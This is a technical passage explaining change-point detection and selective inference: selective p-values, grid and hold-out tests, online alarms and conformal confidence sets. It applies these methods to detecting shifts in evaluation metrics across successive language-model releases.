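*Computing Valid p-value for Optimal Changepoint by Selective Inference using Dynamic Programming* (Duy, Toda and colleagues, 2020) does the same for an algorithm that finds the best set of change points all at once. In its example, the algorithm detects six changes, so the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/6, or about 0.008. One false detection is significant with its ordinary p-value of 0.001 but not with its selective p-value of 0.025. Three real changes had p-values of 0.999, 0.013 and 1.0 in a test based on binary segmentation with its extra conditions. With only the necessary conditions, all three p-values were at or below 0.00001. Adding unnecessary conditions can therefore hide a change that is obvious from the data.

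Another way to recover power is to add a little random noise to the scores before running the algorithm, then average over that noise when calculating the p-value. Hyun and colleagues found that this made tests more powerful. However, the noise makes the algorithm worse at finding changes, and the p-value varies slightly from one run to the next. *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026) describes a newer way to do the averaging. In 200 simulated series of 200 points each, the method's p-values were close to the uniform distribution that a valid test produces under the null hypothesis.

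### Choosing metrics as well as a release

Umezu and Takeuchi extended the polyhedral lemma from a single series to a table of metrics. Their algorithms rank the metrics at each boundary by the absolute size of their CUSUM scores and add the scores up with fixed weights. The number of metrics to include can be fixed or chosen from the data. To describe the selection with linear inequalities, they condition on the sign of every metric's score and the ranking of the metrics at every boundary. Removing these extra conditions would require going through every combination of signs and rankings, and 20 metrics have about 2.6 × 10²⁴ combinations at a single boundary, which is too many to go through.

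The test held its false positive rate at 5% in simulated tables of 20 metrics and 100 time points, with and without correlation between metrics and between times. An older method that relies on a long record failed to hold that rate, and its false positive rate rose when Umezu and Takeuchi increased the number of metrics from 1 to 100 while keeping 100 time points. This matters for release data, where metrics usually outnumber releases.

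They also applied their test to DNA copy numbers from 46 lymphoma patients, where patients correspond to metrics and positions along a chromosome correspond to releases. On chromosome 1, the algorithm found 54 change points, of which 11 were significant at the 5% level. Each p-value covers all the patients selected at that change point together, so a p-value of 0.044 at one change point with 23 selected patients does not establish a change in any particular patient.

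In *Valid and Exact Statistical Inference for Multi-dimensional Multiple Change-Points by Selective Inference*, Sugiyama, Toda and colleagues (2021) give each selected metric its own p-value. Their algorithm has three settings: the number of change points $K$, the window length $L$ and the tolerance $W$. Applied to releases, it first computes a local CUSUM score for each metric at each boundary between releases, using only the $L$ releases on either side. If $W$ is above zero, it adds the scores at boundaries up to $W$ releases away, so metrics that shift at slightly different times can count towards the same change point.

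The algorithm then uses a scan statistic to decide which metrics to include. For a metric set $\theta$ containing $|\theta|$ metrics with scores $Z_j$, this is

$$C(\theta)=\frac{\sum_{j\in\theta}Z_j^2-|\theta|}{\sqrt{2|\theta|}}.$$

If nothing changed, if $W$ is zero, and if the scores are independent with variance 1, the sum of squares has mean $|\theta|$ and variance $2|\theta|$. The statistic therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for any set fixed in advance, which makes small and large sets comparable. With differences of 2.2 and 1.9, it is 2.7 for A alone and 3.2 for A and B together, so the algorithm selects both. With 2.2 and 0.5, it is 2.7 for A alone and 1.5 for the pair, so the algorithm selects only A. The best set of any size consists of the metrics with the largest absolute scores, so the algorithm can sort the metrics and compare $D$ sets instead of all $2^D-1$.

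A tolerance above zero adds several scores together and increases their variance, but the formula still subtracts only $|\theta|$. The algorithm will tend to include more unchanged metrics, which produces more tests. The p-values remain valid because they account for whatever rule the algorithm uses.

Dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones, finds the $K$ boundaries with the highest total. Let $F_k(r)$ be the best total for $k$ change points in the record up to release $r$, and let $C_m(\theta)$ be the scan statistic at boundary $m$. Then

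$$F_k(r)=\max_{m\le r-L}\left[F_{k-1}(m)+\max_\theta C_m(\theta)\right].$$

Change points are at least $L$ releases apart and at least $L$ from either end of the record. The algorithm always returns $K$ of them, even if nothing changed, so the tests have to separate real changes from noise.

For a change point after release $\tau$ and a selected metric $j$, the null hypothesis is

$$\frac{1}{L-W}\sum_{u=\tau-L+1}^{\tau-W}\mu_{j,u}=\frac{1}{L-W}\sum_{u=\tau+W+1}^{\tau+L}\mu_{j,u}.$$

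The test compares the average of $L-W$ releases before the change point with the average of $L-W$ releases after it, skipping the $W$ releases nearest the change point on each side. The selection event is only that the output contains this release and this metric, so the other change points and metrics may differ.

Sugiyama and colleagues find $\mathcal Z$ by searching along the line. They start with $z$ at a very large negative value, run the algorithm on the resulting table and record every comparison it makes. Because the scan statistic squares the scores, each comparison is a quadratic inequality in $z$. Solving these inequalities gives the interval in which every step of the algorithm has the same result. They then move $z$ just past the end of the interval and run the algorithm again, repeating this until they have covered the line. $\mathcal Z$ is the union of the intervals in which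 the output contains the tested pair. This search removes the conditions on signs and rankings without listing all their combinations, because only a few combinations occur along the line.

### Simulations and real data

Sugiyama and colleagues compared four methods on simulated tables that contained no change, with 1,000 tables per setting. The tables had 5 metrics and 20 to 50 time points, or 30 time points and a varying number of metrics. With $K=2$, $L=5$ and $W=3$, each test compared two averages, each taken over two points. The noise was either independent or autocorrelated, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring times. The data-splitting method found change points using the odd-numbered times and tested them using the even-numbered ones, or the reverse.

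| Method | Independent noise | Autocorrelated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | Above 5% | Above 5% |
| Data splitting | Held 5% | Above 5% |
| Conditioning on every step of the algorithm | Held 5% | Held 5% |
| Conditioning on the selected pair only | Held 5% | Held 5% |

Splitting the series into odd- and even-numbered times fails when the noise is autocorrelated, because neighbouring points share part of their noise. A chance fall at the odd-numbered times then also appears at the even-numbered ones.

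The power simulations used five metrics over 30 time points, with shifts of one to four standard deviations after the 10th and 20th points. One metric changed at both points, two changed only at the first and two only at the second. Among changes located to within two time points, conditioning on the selected pair alone led to far more rejections than conditioning on every step of the algorithm. These rejection rates exclude changes the algorithm missed, so the chance of both finding and confirming a change is lower. The simulated metrics were also independent, but metrics in an evaluation suite often are not.

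Sugiyama and colleagues then analysed the lymphoma data with their own method, set to find ten change points on each chromosome. On chromosome 1, every selected change in every selected patient was significant under the ordinary test, but only some were significant under the selective test. They found a similar pattern in 77 signals from body-worn sensors recorded during daily activities. Neither data set shows how many of the discarded findings were false, because nobody knew the true change points for each patient or sensor. The sensor p-values may also be inaccurate, because the covariance estimates ignored correlation between signals from the same body.

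A selective test is not always more powerful than a simple correction for every possible choice. Yamada, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Anomaly Detection in the Frequency Domain with Statistical Reliability*, found that their selective test detected changes in vibration frequencies much better than Bonferroni did. But their Bonferroni correction covered every possible group of at least 257 frequencies, an astronomically large number of groups. A table of 20 metrics and 12 releases has only 220 comparisons between neighbouring releases.

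Suppose an algorithm picks the largest of 220 independent standardised differences. If nothing else changed, the second largest will typically be about 2.95, so the largest must reach about 3.78 for a selective p-value of 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is lower, at 3.69. The selective test therefore has no advantage for this simple search, and it does worse if a second metric really changed and its difference is close to the largest.

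### What a rejection means

Rejecting the null hypothesis of Sugiyama and colleagues shows that a metric's true average differs between the windows before and after the selected change point. It does not show that the metric changed at that release.

Suppose the algorithm puts a change after release 6, with $L=5$ and $W=1$. The test compares releases 2 to 5 with releases 8 to 11. If the metric shifted between releases 3 and 4 instead, the two averages still differ, so rejecting is correct even though the date is off by three releases. A gradual drift can also lead to a correct rejection, although no single release is responsible.

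A small p-value therefore does not provide a confidence set for the date. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *TUNE* that a null hypothesis about the exact location would be too strict, since even the best estimate can miss the true change point by several observations. They treat a detection as correct if a change lies within a chosen distance of it. That may be accurate enough for a genome with thousands of positions, but in a record of 12 releases, being off by three releases can mean blaming the wrong model.

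The algorithm tests only the metrics it selected, so a metric it left out may also have changed. So may a selected metric with a large p-value, particularly if a close competitor made the test weak. *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) treats finding the affected metrics as a separate problem that comes after detection.

### Several findings from one table

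A selective p-value limits the error for one selected pair of release and metric. If the pair's null hypothesis is true, the probability of rejecting it, given that the algorithm selected it, is α. Adding this up over all the pairs gives

$$E[\text{false findings}]=\alpha\times E[\text{selected pairs whose null hypothesis is true}].$$

If nothing changed and the algorithm returns two change points with three metrics each, the analyst runs six tests and should expect 0.3 false findings at the 5% level. If the six tests were independent, the probability of at least one false finding (the family-wise error rate) would be 26%, even though each p-value is valid.

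Jia and colleagues point out that corrections such as dividing 0.05 by the number of selected pairs are not guaranteed to control error when the number of detections depends on the data. A p-value that conditions on a single pair is uniform across all the tables in which the algorithm selects that pair. The number of other selected pairs varies among those tables and may be related to the p-value.

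The analyst can instead divide 0.05 by the largest number of pairs the algorithm could return, which is $K\times D$. The expected number of false findings and the probability of at least one are then both at most 0.05. With one change point and 20 metrics, the cut-off is 0.0025. The analyst can also condition every p-value on the complete list of selected pairs. The number of pairs is then the same in all the tables under comparison, so dividing 0.05 by that number is valid, but the extra conditions reduce power.

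Jia and colleagues use a single threshold instead of selective p-values. They compute the same two-window statistic at every possible change point, find the distribution of its maximum when nothing changes, and use the upper 5% point as the threshold for any change point that any algorithm reports. At a location with no change nearby, the statistic depends only on noise, so the probability that at least one such location passes the threshold is no higher than the probability that the maximum does in a record without changes.

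The same argument works for individual metrics if the maximum also runs over all D of them. The analyst doesn't need to describe the algorithm, but the observations must be independent over time. In general, the guarantee is only approximate for short records. With normal noise of known variance, simulating the maximum gives the threshold directly.

### Applying the test to successive releases

The normal distribution describes scores close to zero or one poorly. A model that passes 99% of the time on a metric with 57 prompts gets a perfect score in 56% of runs. It fails three or more prompts in about 2% of runs, but under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance that probability would be 0.06%. Selective p-values are ratios of such tail probabilities, so errors of this size can make them meaningless.

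Yamada and colleagues found that their test held its error rate under five kinds of mildly non-normal noise. The noise was at most 0.04 from a standard normal distribution in Wasserstein distance, whereas the score in this example is more than 0.3 away. The most direct remedy is to use more prompts or harder ones. With 1,000 prompts, the model would fail about ten, and the normal approximation would be much better.

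The test also needs the covariance matrix $V$, which the studies above took from data known to contain no change. Sugiyama and colleagues used 18 healthy people for the lymphoma data and a long period of lying down for the sensor data. Releases have no such control group, because every release is a different model. Rerunning one release many times measures the noise in its responses and any correlation between metrics that comes from a shared grader, but not the ordinary variation between releases, which $V$ must include to support a claim that a shift was unusual.

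An error in the assumed standard deviation of the noise changes the selective p-value considerably. In the example with three releases, the p-value was 0.033 with an assumed standard deviation of 1, but it would be 0.18 if the true value were 1.5. An analyst with a dozen releases could easily underestimate the standard deviation by that much.

Hyun and colleagues describe a test for a single series that works without knowing the variance. It also conditions on the sum of the squared observations, which makes the unknown variance cancel out. But it assumes that the true level is constant between the estimated change points, and a metric that improves steadily would violate this assumption. Yamada and colleagues estimated the variance from the same data they tested and still held the error rate at the 1%, 5% and 10% levels. They used the largest within-segment variance because the estimates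 tended to be too low. Their series had at least 20,000 observations, so the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on 12 releases.

Correlation between releases is easier to handle if it comes from testing every release on the same items. If every pair of releases is equally correlated, the shared noise cancels, as it does in the CUSUM score. The analyst then needs only the standard deviation of the remaining noise, and can estimate it from paired results on the items.

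Other patterns of correlation do not cancel. If noise carries over from one release to the next, $V$ must include that correlation. Yamada and colleagues tested the effect of leaving it out, using correlations between neighbouring observations of 0.025 to 0.1. The error rate stayed under control when the correlation was weak but not as it increased. Correlation between metrics matters too, because moving one metric along the line then moves the others with it. For 20 metrics, $V$ must include 190 such correlations.

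Short records limit the choice of window. Every tested change point needs $L$ releases before it and $L$ after it, so the analyst has to wait for $L$ releases before testing a suspected change. OpenAI's August table has five releases. With $L=2$, only the boundaries before the May and June updates can be tested, which excludes the fall in the sexual content score at GPT-5.6 Sol. Setting $L=1$ makes the newest release testable but compares one score with another. With independent noise, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/(L-W)}$. A shift of two standard deviations is 2.8 standard errors with four releases on each side and 1.4 with one, before any correction for selection.

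The settings $K$, $L$ and $W$ must also not depend on the scores, unless the selection event includes how the analyst chose them. Sugiyama and colleagues reported their sensor results for eight combinations of settings. If an analyst tried all eight and kept the one with the smallest p-value, that p-value would not account for the choice among them. Yamada and colleagues found too many false positives when tests conditioned on only part of the selection. Their algorithm finds change points by dynamic programming and then refines them with a random search, but those tests conditioned only on the dynamic programming.

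Hyun and colleagues note that the selection event can include a rule for choosing the number of change points, with some loss of power. This works because a computer can rerun the rule on every table along the line, which it cannot do for an analyst's decision to start searching after noticing an odd chart.

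## Deciding which metrics changed at an estimated change point

Selective p-values cover only the pairs of release and metric that an algorithm picked. In *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026) assume that a change happened and ask which groups of metrics it affected. Their tests work with any change-point algorithm and need no description of how it made its choice, but they do need a limit on how far the estimated change point can be from the true one.

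### How the estimated boundary distorts the comparison

An analyst can decide which metrics changed by comparing each metric's scores before and after the estimated change point, but if the record contains several changes, a misplaced boundary can distort the comparison. Suppose that refusals fell after release 4 and politeness fell after release 8, but the algorithm puts the first change after release 3. To test the later change, the analyst compares releases 4 to 8 with releases 9 to 12. Release 4 still has the old, higher refusal rate, so refusals seem to fall at the later change as well.

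Leaving out the releases near each estimated boundary prevents this contamination, but a selection bias remains. The algorithm chose the boundary because scores on its two sides differed, and noise in every metric influenced that choice. If politeness scores happened by chance to be low from release 7 onwards, the algorithm was more likely to place a boundary after release 6. Testing politeness at that boundary then counts the same chance fall a second time. The bias is worst when the real change is small, because noise then has more influence on the boundary's location.

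### The grid test

Suppose the estimated change point is within δ releases of the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha_0$. The grid test compares a metric before and after each boundary within δ releases of the estimate. It concludes that the metric changed only if every comparison is significant at level $\alpha_1$, so its p-value is in effect the largest of the individual p-values. For example, if the estimate is after release 6 and δ = 2, the possible boundaries are after releases 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If their p-values are 0.01, 0.004, 0.002, 0.03 and 0.08, the grid test does not reject at the 5% level, because 0.08 is too large.

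The proof that this controls the error rate is short. Write $b$ for the true boundary and $\hat b$ for the estimate. If the metric did not change, then

$$P(\text{all boundaries reject})\le P(|\hat b-b|>\delta)+P(\text{the test at } b \text{ rejects})\le\alpha_0+\alpha_1.$$

The true boundary is among those tried unless the estimate is more than δ away from it, which has probability at most $\alpha_0$. When the true boundary is included, the grid test can reject only if the test at that boundary rejects. That test has its usual error rate because the true boundary does not depend on the noise. Trying more boundaries needs no correction, because each one makes rejection harder.

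If there are other changes on both sides, the outer ends of the two periods are also uncertain. Trying every combination of the three boundaries takes up to $(2\delta+1)^3$ tests, or 125 for δ = 2. Ouerfelli and colleagues reduce this number by restricting the boundaries to a coarser grid. With a grid step of 2δ, at most eight tests remain, but each test skips the observations between two neighbouring grid points.

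### The hold-out test

The hold-out test uses some time points, such as the odd-numbered ones, to locate the change and the others to test it. If the record has one change, the test data are independent of the estimated boundary, and the error rate is at most $\alpha_1$ however inaccurate the estimate is. The same bound holds if nothing changed. The proof for the grid test requires a true boundary, so an analyst using that test needs separate evidence of a change. With several changes, the hold-out test also has to skip observations near the neighbouring boundaries, and its error rate is again at most $\alpha_0+\alpha_1$.

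Both tests assume that observations at different times are independent. In simulations by Sugiyama and colleagues, splitting by odd and even time points failed when noise carried over from one time to the next. An analyst of language models can split the items instead, which keeps every release in both halves.

When an analyst tests $L$ groups of metrics, the probability of wrongly flagging at least one is at most $\alpha_0+L\alpha_1$. The location risk $\alpha_0$ counts only once because all the groups share one estimated boundary. To keep this family-wise error rate to at most 10% for 20 separate metrics with $\alpha_0=0.05$, the analyst would test each metric at the 0.25% level.

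Adding up the error rates is stricter than necessary when metrics are correlated. Peng and colleagues rank the scores within each metric and shuffle the time order of all the metrics together, which preserves the correlation between them. This gives exact control of the family-wise error rate without the extra strictness of adding up the error rates.

### Simulations and household electricity

Ouerfelli and colleagues simulated series of 500 time points and five metrics, with one change in the middle. The change shifted a group of three metrics and left a group of two unchanged. They compared the periods before and after a boundary using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that also responds to changes in spread or correlation. They obtained p-values by shuffling the observations between the two periods. The table shows how often each test flagged each group over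 10,000 runs, with shift sizes in standard deviations.

| Test | Shifted group, shift 0.15 | Unchanged group, shift 0.15 | Shifted group, shift 0.3 | Unchanged group, shift 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid test | 14% | 1% | 90% | 3% |
| Hold-out test | 15% | 5% | 74% | 5% |
| Uncorrected, at the estimated boundary | 80% | 25% | 100% | 10% |
| Ordinary test at the true boundary | 63% | 5% | 100% | 6% |

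With the smaller shift, the uncorrected test flagged the shifted group more often than a test at the true boundary did. The extra detections came from searching for a boundary, not from greater power to detect the shift, and the same search raised the error rate in the unchanged group to 25%.

When the shift is small, valid tests find the right group less often than uncorrected tests. At 0.15 standard deviations, the grid test flagged exactly the right group in 13% of runs and the uncorrected test in 68%. The difference disappeared for larger shifts, and at 0.4 standard deviations the figures were 96% and 93%.

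The position of the change mattered as much as its size. When only a tenth of the series lay on one side of a 0.3 shift, the grid test found the shifted group in 3% of runs and the hold-out test in 22%, while a test at the true boundary found it in 79%. A change at the newest release always has this problem because little data follows it. Both tests also needed larger shifts when the series had more changes. To find the affected group almost every time, they needed shifts of about 0.7 with two changes and about 0.9 with three.

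A change in a single metric can be hard to detect when the metric is tested as part of a large group. In a simulation with 50 metrics in groups of 30 and 20, all the tests had low power when only one metric in the larger group shifted. The uncorrected test also wrongly flagged the unchanged group in more than 30% of runs.

The real data were 661 minutes of electricity use in one house, from a Sunday evening to the following morning. One group of meters covered the kitchen and laundry, and the other covered heating and hot water. The algorithm found one change, at 02:11, when the heating equipment switched off. All the tests gave p = 0.001 for heating, the smallest value possible with 1,000 shuffles. For the kitchen and laundry, the p-values were 0.52 uncorrected, 0.45 for the grid test and 0.78 for the hold-out test. Ouerfelli and colleagues point out that the change was too obvious to reveal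 differences between the methods. The theory also requires successive minutes to be independent, and they were not, because the meters recorded a refrigerator switching on and off in a regular cycle.

### What the tests need, and a record of 12 releases

The analyst has to choose the groups before seeing the scores. Grouping four metrics because they all fell adds a selection that the error rate does not account for. The categories in a suite's documentation are a safer choice, although a significant result for a group does not identify which of its metrics changed. Making every metric its own group solves this problem but requires more tests. Even then, the tests can miss a change that affects only the relationship between groups, for example if refusals and politeness begin to rise and fall together while each keeps its old distribution.

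The algorithm must also find the right number of changes, and the analyst has to know δ. Ouerfelli and colleagues take δ from a theorem about their change-point algorithm:

$$\delta=\frac{C\kappa}{\Delta^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha_0}+\log n+1\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of time points and κ is the number of periods, so κ = 2 for one change. $\Delta^2$ is the squared maximum mean discrepancy between neighbouring periods, which cannot exceed 2 in the version the paper uses. The theorem proves the formula for C = 148. With 12 releases, one change and $\alpha_0=0.05$, δ would be at least 959 releases. Even for the paper's series of 500 points, it would be at least 1,511.

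They therefore replace 148 with 0.15, a value based on simulated series of 100 to 1,000 points, and estimate $\Delta^2$ from the data. For a large change with $\Delta^2=1$ in a record of 12 releases, this makes δ about two releases. The guarantee then depends on the simulations rather than the theorem, and the simulated series were all much longer than a record of releases.

If the change point is estimated to fall after release 6 of 12, with a possible error of two releases either way, only releases 1 to 4 and 9 to 12 are certain to be on the correct side. The grid test can still use all 12 releases, but a wrong boundary mixes old and new behaviour, which lowers the expected score. For a shift of two standard deviations, the expected CUSUM score is 3.5σ at the true boundary and 2.4σ at the boundaries two releases away. When only one metric is tested, its score has to pass the 1.96σ threshold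 at all five candidate boundaries. Testing 20 metrics at the 0.25% level raises this threshold to 3.02σ, and the shift would have to be about 2.5σ for the expected score to reach it at the outermost boundaries.

The change also has to be more than δ releases from both ends of the record. With 12 releases and δ = 2, the grid test can assess changes after releases 3 to 9. It never rejects for later changes, so it cannot attribute a change to either of the two newest releases. If there are two changes, each of the three periods has to be longer than 2δ, which is at least five releases here. That requires at least 15 releases, so the grid test cannot be used for two changes in a record of 12.

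The hold-out test is limited instead by the number of releases. If the odd-numbered releases locate a change after release 6, the analyst compares releases 2, 4 and 6 with releases 8, 10 and 12. There are only 20 ways to divide six releases into two groups of three, and swapping the two groups gives the same distance. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level however large the shift is.

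### Naming the metrics after an alarm

*Inference in high-dimensional online changepoint detection* (Chen, Wang and Samworth, 2023) deals with monitoring, where data arrive one observation at a time and an alarm sounds when a change seems to have occurred. After the alarm, the method gives a confidence interval for the change point and a list of affected metrics.

In the simplest case, there is one metric, whose scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the change. For a trial shift of size $b$, the method subtracts $b/2$ from every score and keeps a running total of the results, working backwards from the alarm. If the shift really is $b$, the adjusted scores average $b/2$ after the change and $-b/2$ before it, so the running total tends to peak at the change. For example, if $b=1$ and the last six scores are 0.2, −0.4, 1.1, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9, the totals going backwards are 0.4,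 1.5, 1.3, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.7. The fourth total is the largest, so the best estimate is that the last four scores came after the change. Chen and colleagues call the estimated number of scores after the change the tail length.

For a whole suite, the method keeps a tail length for every metric and for a range of trial shifts in both directions. When the alarm sounds at time $N$, it takes these steps:

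1. It picks an anchor, the metric and trial shift whose tail contains the strongest evidence of a change in the other metrics.
2. For every other metric $j$, it adds up the scores over the anchor's tail, of length $t$, and divides by $\sqrt t$ to get a standardised sum $E_j$.
3. It lists metric $j$ as changed if $|E_j|\ge b_{\min}\sqrt t+d$, where $b_{\min}$ is the smallest trial shift and $d$ is a margin for noise.
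4. For each listed metric, it finds the largest trial shift $\tilde b_j$ that satisfies the same inequality, along with that metric's own tail length $t_j$ for this shift. The confidence interval runs from $N-\min_j\left(t_j+4d^2/\tilde b_j^2\right)$ to $N$.

The theory assumes that observations are independent over time and normally distributed, with a known mean and standard deviation before the change, but it allows any correlation between metrics. Chen and colleagues extend the results to data with similarly light tails, such as scores with fixed upper and lower limits. The analyst also supplies β, a lower limit on the overall shift (the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in all metrics). Setting β too low keeps the interval valid but makes it longer.

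These assumptions suit a long stream of responses from one version of a model much better than a table of releases.

In simulations with 100 or 500 metrics, the 95% intervals contained the change point in 94.5% to 98.3% of runs. When two of 100 metrics changed, with an overall shift of two standard deviations and β also set to 2, the alarm came an average of 12.6 observations after the change and the interval averaged 33.7 observations. Spreading the same overall shift across all 100 metrics raised these averages to 27.7 and 81.8. Chen and colleagues also applied a method for fixed records to the data up to the alarm. In the example with two changed metrics, its intervals contained the change point only 82.5% of the time and averaged 475 observations. The theory behind that method requires a substantial share of the data on each side of the change, but an alarm that works well comes soon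 after the change, so very little of the data is from after it.

Chen and colleagues then applied their own method to seasonally adjusted weekly deaths in the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. It raised an alarm for the week ending 28 March 2020 and listed New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Michigan and Louisiana. They caution that the adjusted data still depended on earlier weeks, which their theory does not allow.

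The guarantees apply to a single alarm. An analyst who keeps monitoring and adding metrics to the list needs error control over repeated looks, which *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) addresses.

### Falsely included metrics and missed metrics

Chen and colleagues prove separate guarantees for the two ways a metric set can be wrong. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the list contains no unchanged metrics, and this holds as soon as the alarm sounds. The guarantee does not cover the anchor, which the method leaves off the list. If the analyst adds the anchor, the list also includes every strongly affected metric with probability at least $1-\alpha$, but only after the analyst has collected many more observations. A metric counts as strongly affected if its shift is at least

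$$\frac{\text{overall shift}}{\sqrt{s\log_2(2D)}},$$

where $D$ is the number of metrics and $s$ is roughly the number that account for most of the change. With 20 metrics, $s=4$ and an overall shift of four standard deviations, the minimum is about 0.87 standard deviations.

In the simulations of this second guarantee, the list had no false inclusions in at least 99.6% of runs and contained every strongly affected metric in at least 95.6%. Chen and colleagues collected between about 90 and 3,500 further observations after the alarm, depending on the setting. Without these extra observations, the list still had few false inclusions but often missed affected metrics.

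Avoiding omissions requires a minimum effect size, because the smaller a metric's shift, the harder its scores are to tell apart from those of an unchanged metric. A test that flags unchanged metrics 5% of the time will flag a metric with a tiny shift only slightly more often, so it will miss that metric nearly 95% of the time. False inclusions can be avoided without a minimum effect size, because an unchanged metric has the same distribution however much the others moved.

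Chen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem. Suppose an alarm usually comes within $r$ observations of a change, and at least $m \ge 15$ metrics shift by at most $1/(8\sqrt r)$ standard deviations. Then, in the worst case, any method that uses the data up to the alarm makes at least $m/32$ errors on average, counting both false inclusions and omissions.

Quanz and Dette (2025), in *Practically significant change points in high dimension*, reach a similar conclusion for fixed records. As the record grows, the probability that their estimate of the metric set is exactly right approaches one, provided that every nonzero shift exceeds a minimum size. This minimum falls as the record gets longer and rises with the number of metrics. They argue that, when there are many metrics, it is rarely plausible that none of them changed, which is also true of successive model releases,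 so they propose testing whether a change exceeds a size that matters in practice.

Finding every metric that changed can require many releases. Suppose that five of 20 metrics changed, that the boundary is known, and that the noise is independent with known standard deviation σ. With four releases on each side and the threshold of 3.02 standard errors, the analyst has a 95% chance of finding all five only if each shifted by at least 3.8σ. If each shifted by 2σ, the analyst would need 15 releases on each side for the same chance.

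## Confidence sets for when the change happened

The grid test relies on the estimated boundary being within a distance δ of the true one. A confidence set replaces that limit with a list of dates. For each candidate date, the analyst tests the null hypothesis that the change happened on that date, and the set contains every date that is not rejected.

If each test has a 5% error rate, the dates that are not rejected form a 95% confidence set, however many dates the analyst tests. The analyst needs no Bonferroni correction because only one candidate is the true date, and the set misses it only if the test of that date wrongly rejects it. Keeping a wrong date makes the set larger but does not count as an error.

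The analyst can also use the set when choosing metrics, by running the grid test over the boundaries in the set. The location risk $\alpha_0$ is then the probability that the set does not contain the true boundary.

### Reordering the scores on each side of a date

For a fixed record, Hore and Ramdas (2026) build a confidence set in *Conformal changepoint localization* without assuming normal noise or a known variance. They assume that the observations before the change are independent of those after it, and that each group is exchangeable, meaning that reordering its observations does not change their joint distribution.

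To test whether the change came just after observation $t$ of $n$, they compute a plausibility score $S_t$, which should be high if $t$ fits the data well as the only change point. They then shuffle the first $t$ observations among themselves and the last $n-t$ among themselves, and recompute the score. The p-value is the share of all such reorderings whose score is no higher than the observed one:

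$$p_t=\frac{\text{number of reorderings with a score}\le S_t}{t!\,(n-t)!}.$$

The confidence set includes $t$ if $p_t>\alpha$. If $t$ is the true change point, every reordering was as likely as the order that occurred, so $p_t\le\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If the change came earlier, the first $t$ observations contain old behaviour followed by new behaviour. Shuffling mixes the two, so the original order looks unusual compared with the shuffled ones.

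Suppose that a model passes four prompts and then fails four. The plausibility score compares how well a change after $t$ fits the data with how well the best-fitting change point does. To test a change after the sixth response, the analyst shuffles the first six responses, four passes and two failures, which have 15 possible arrangements. The observed arrangement, with both failures at the end, is the only one that a different change point fits perfectly, so it has the lowest score and the p-value is 1/15, or 0.067. For a change after the seventh response, the p-value is 1/35, or 0.029. Repeating the calculation for earlier change points gives a 95% set of 2 to 6, which includes five of the seven possible change points even though the passes and failures are perfectly separated.

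The guarantee holds for any plausibility score, but a poor one produces large sets. The plain difference between the two averages is useless as a score because shuffling within a side does not change its average, so every p-value is 1 and the set contains every date. Giving more weight to observations near the candidate date avoids this. Hore and Ramdas prove that the best score is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data with a change at $t$ divided by their probability with a change at the true date. Since the true date is unknown, they substitute the best-fitting one, and a trained classifier can be used when the distributions are unknown. For long records, they use 300 random reorderings instead of all possible ones.

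The table shows their results with likelihood-ratio scores. The sets for images and text have a 95% level.

| Record | True change | Confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 normal values, mean shifts by two standard deviations | After 400 | 397, 398 and 400 |
| 800 grey-scale images, realistic pictures then sketches | After 350 | 350 to 351 |
| 1,000 film reviews, all positive then all negative | After 400 | 400 to 401 |
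| 1,000 film reviews, 60% positive then 40% positive | After 400 | 326 to 463 |

The last row is the closest to a change in a refusal or pass rate. A shift of 20 percentage points left 138 possible dates.

An earlier method by Dandapanthula and Ramdas ranks observations on each side of a candidate date and checks whether the ranks look random, instead of using whole reorderings. It has the same guarantee, but Hore and Ramdas report that its confidence sets are often wider than necessary. Hore and Ramdas also prove that any method with this guarantee is equivalent to their own with some choice of plausibility score.

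If nothing changed, each candidate date has at least a 95% chance of staying in the set. A set that excludes at least half the dates would then occur at most 10% of the time, so a short set is some evidence that a change occurred.

### When an alarm ends the record

These methods assume that the length of the record does not depend on the data. Suppose instead that the record ends when a monitor sounds an alarm at the first failure. A change raises the failure rate to 5%, and the alarm comes 20 responses later. When the analyst tests the true date, the responses since the change are 19 passes followed by one failure. If all orders were equally likely, the failure would come last only 1 time in 20, so the p-value is 0.05 and the test rejects the true date.

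But the failure had to come last, because it stopped the monitor. The test wrongly rejects the true date whenever the alarm comes on the 20th response after the change or later. The probability of this is 0.95¹⁹, so the "95%" set misses the true date 38% of the time.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, explain that the observations on each side of the change are no longer exchangeable given the time of the alarm, because many reorderings of them would have triggered the alarm earlier or not at all. Their joint distribution given the alarm time is usually too complicated to calculate, so the analyst cannot simply correct the p-values.

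### Why full coverage is impossible

Write $\tau$ for the time of the alarm and $T$ for the first observation after the change. A set built at the alarm can contain only dates up to $\tau$. If the alarm is false and comes before $T$, the set cannot contain $T$. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, turn this into a short proof:

$$P(T\in C)\le P(\tau\ge T)=P_\infty(\tau\ge T),$$

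where $P_\infty$ is the probability if nothing ever changes. The two probabilities on the right are equal because the data before $T$ are the same whether or not a change comes later. A detector with a finite average run length is certain to sound a false alarm eventually, so the right-hand side falls to zero as $T$ grows. No set can therefore have 95% coverage for every possible date.

The limit matters even for short records. With an independent 5% test at every release, no confidence set can contain a change at release 13 more than 54% of the time, and for a change at release 50 the limit is 8%.

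Saha and Ramdas therefore aim for conditional coverage, as a few earlier papers did:

$$P(T\in C\mid\tau\ge T)\ge1-\alpha.$$

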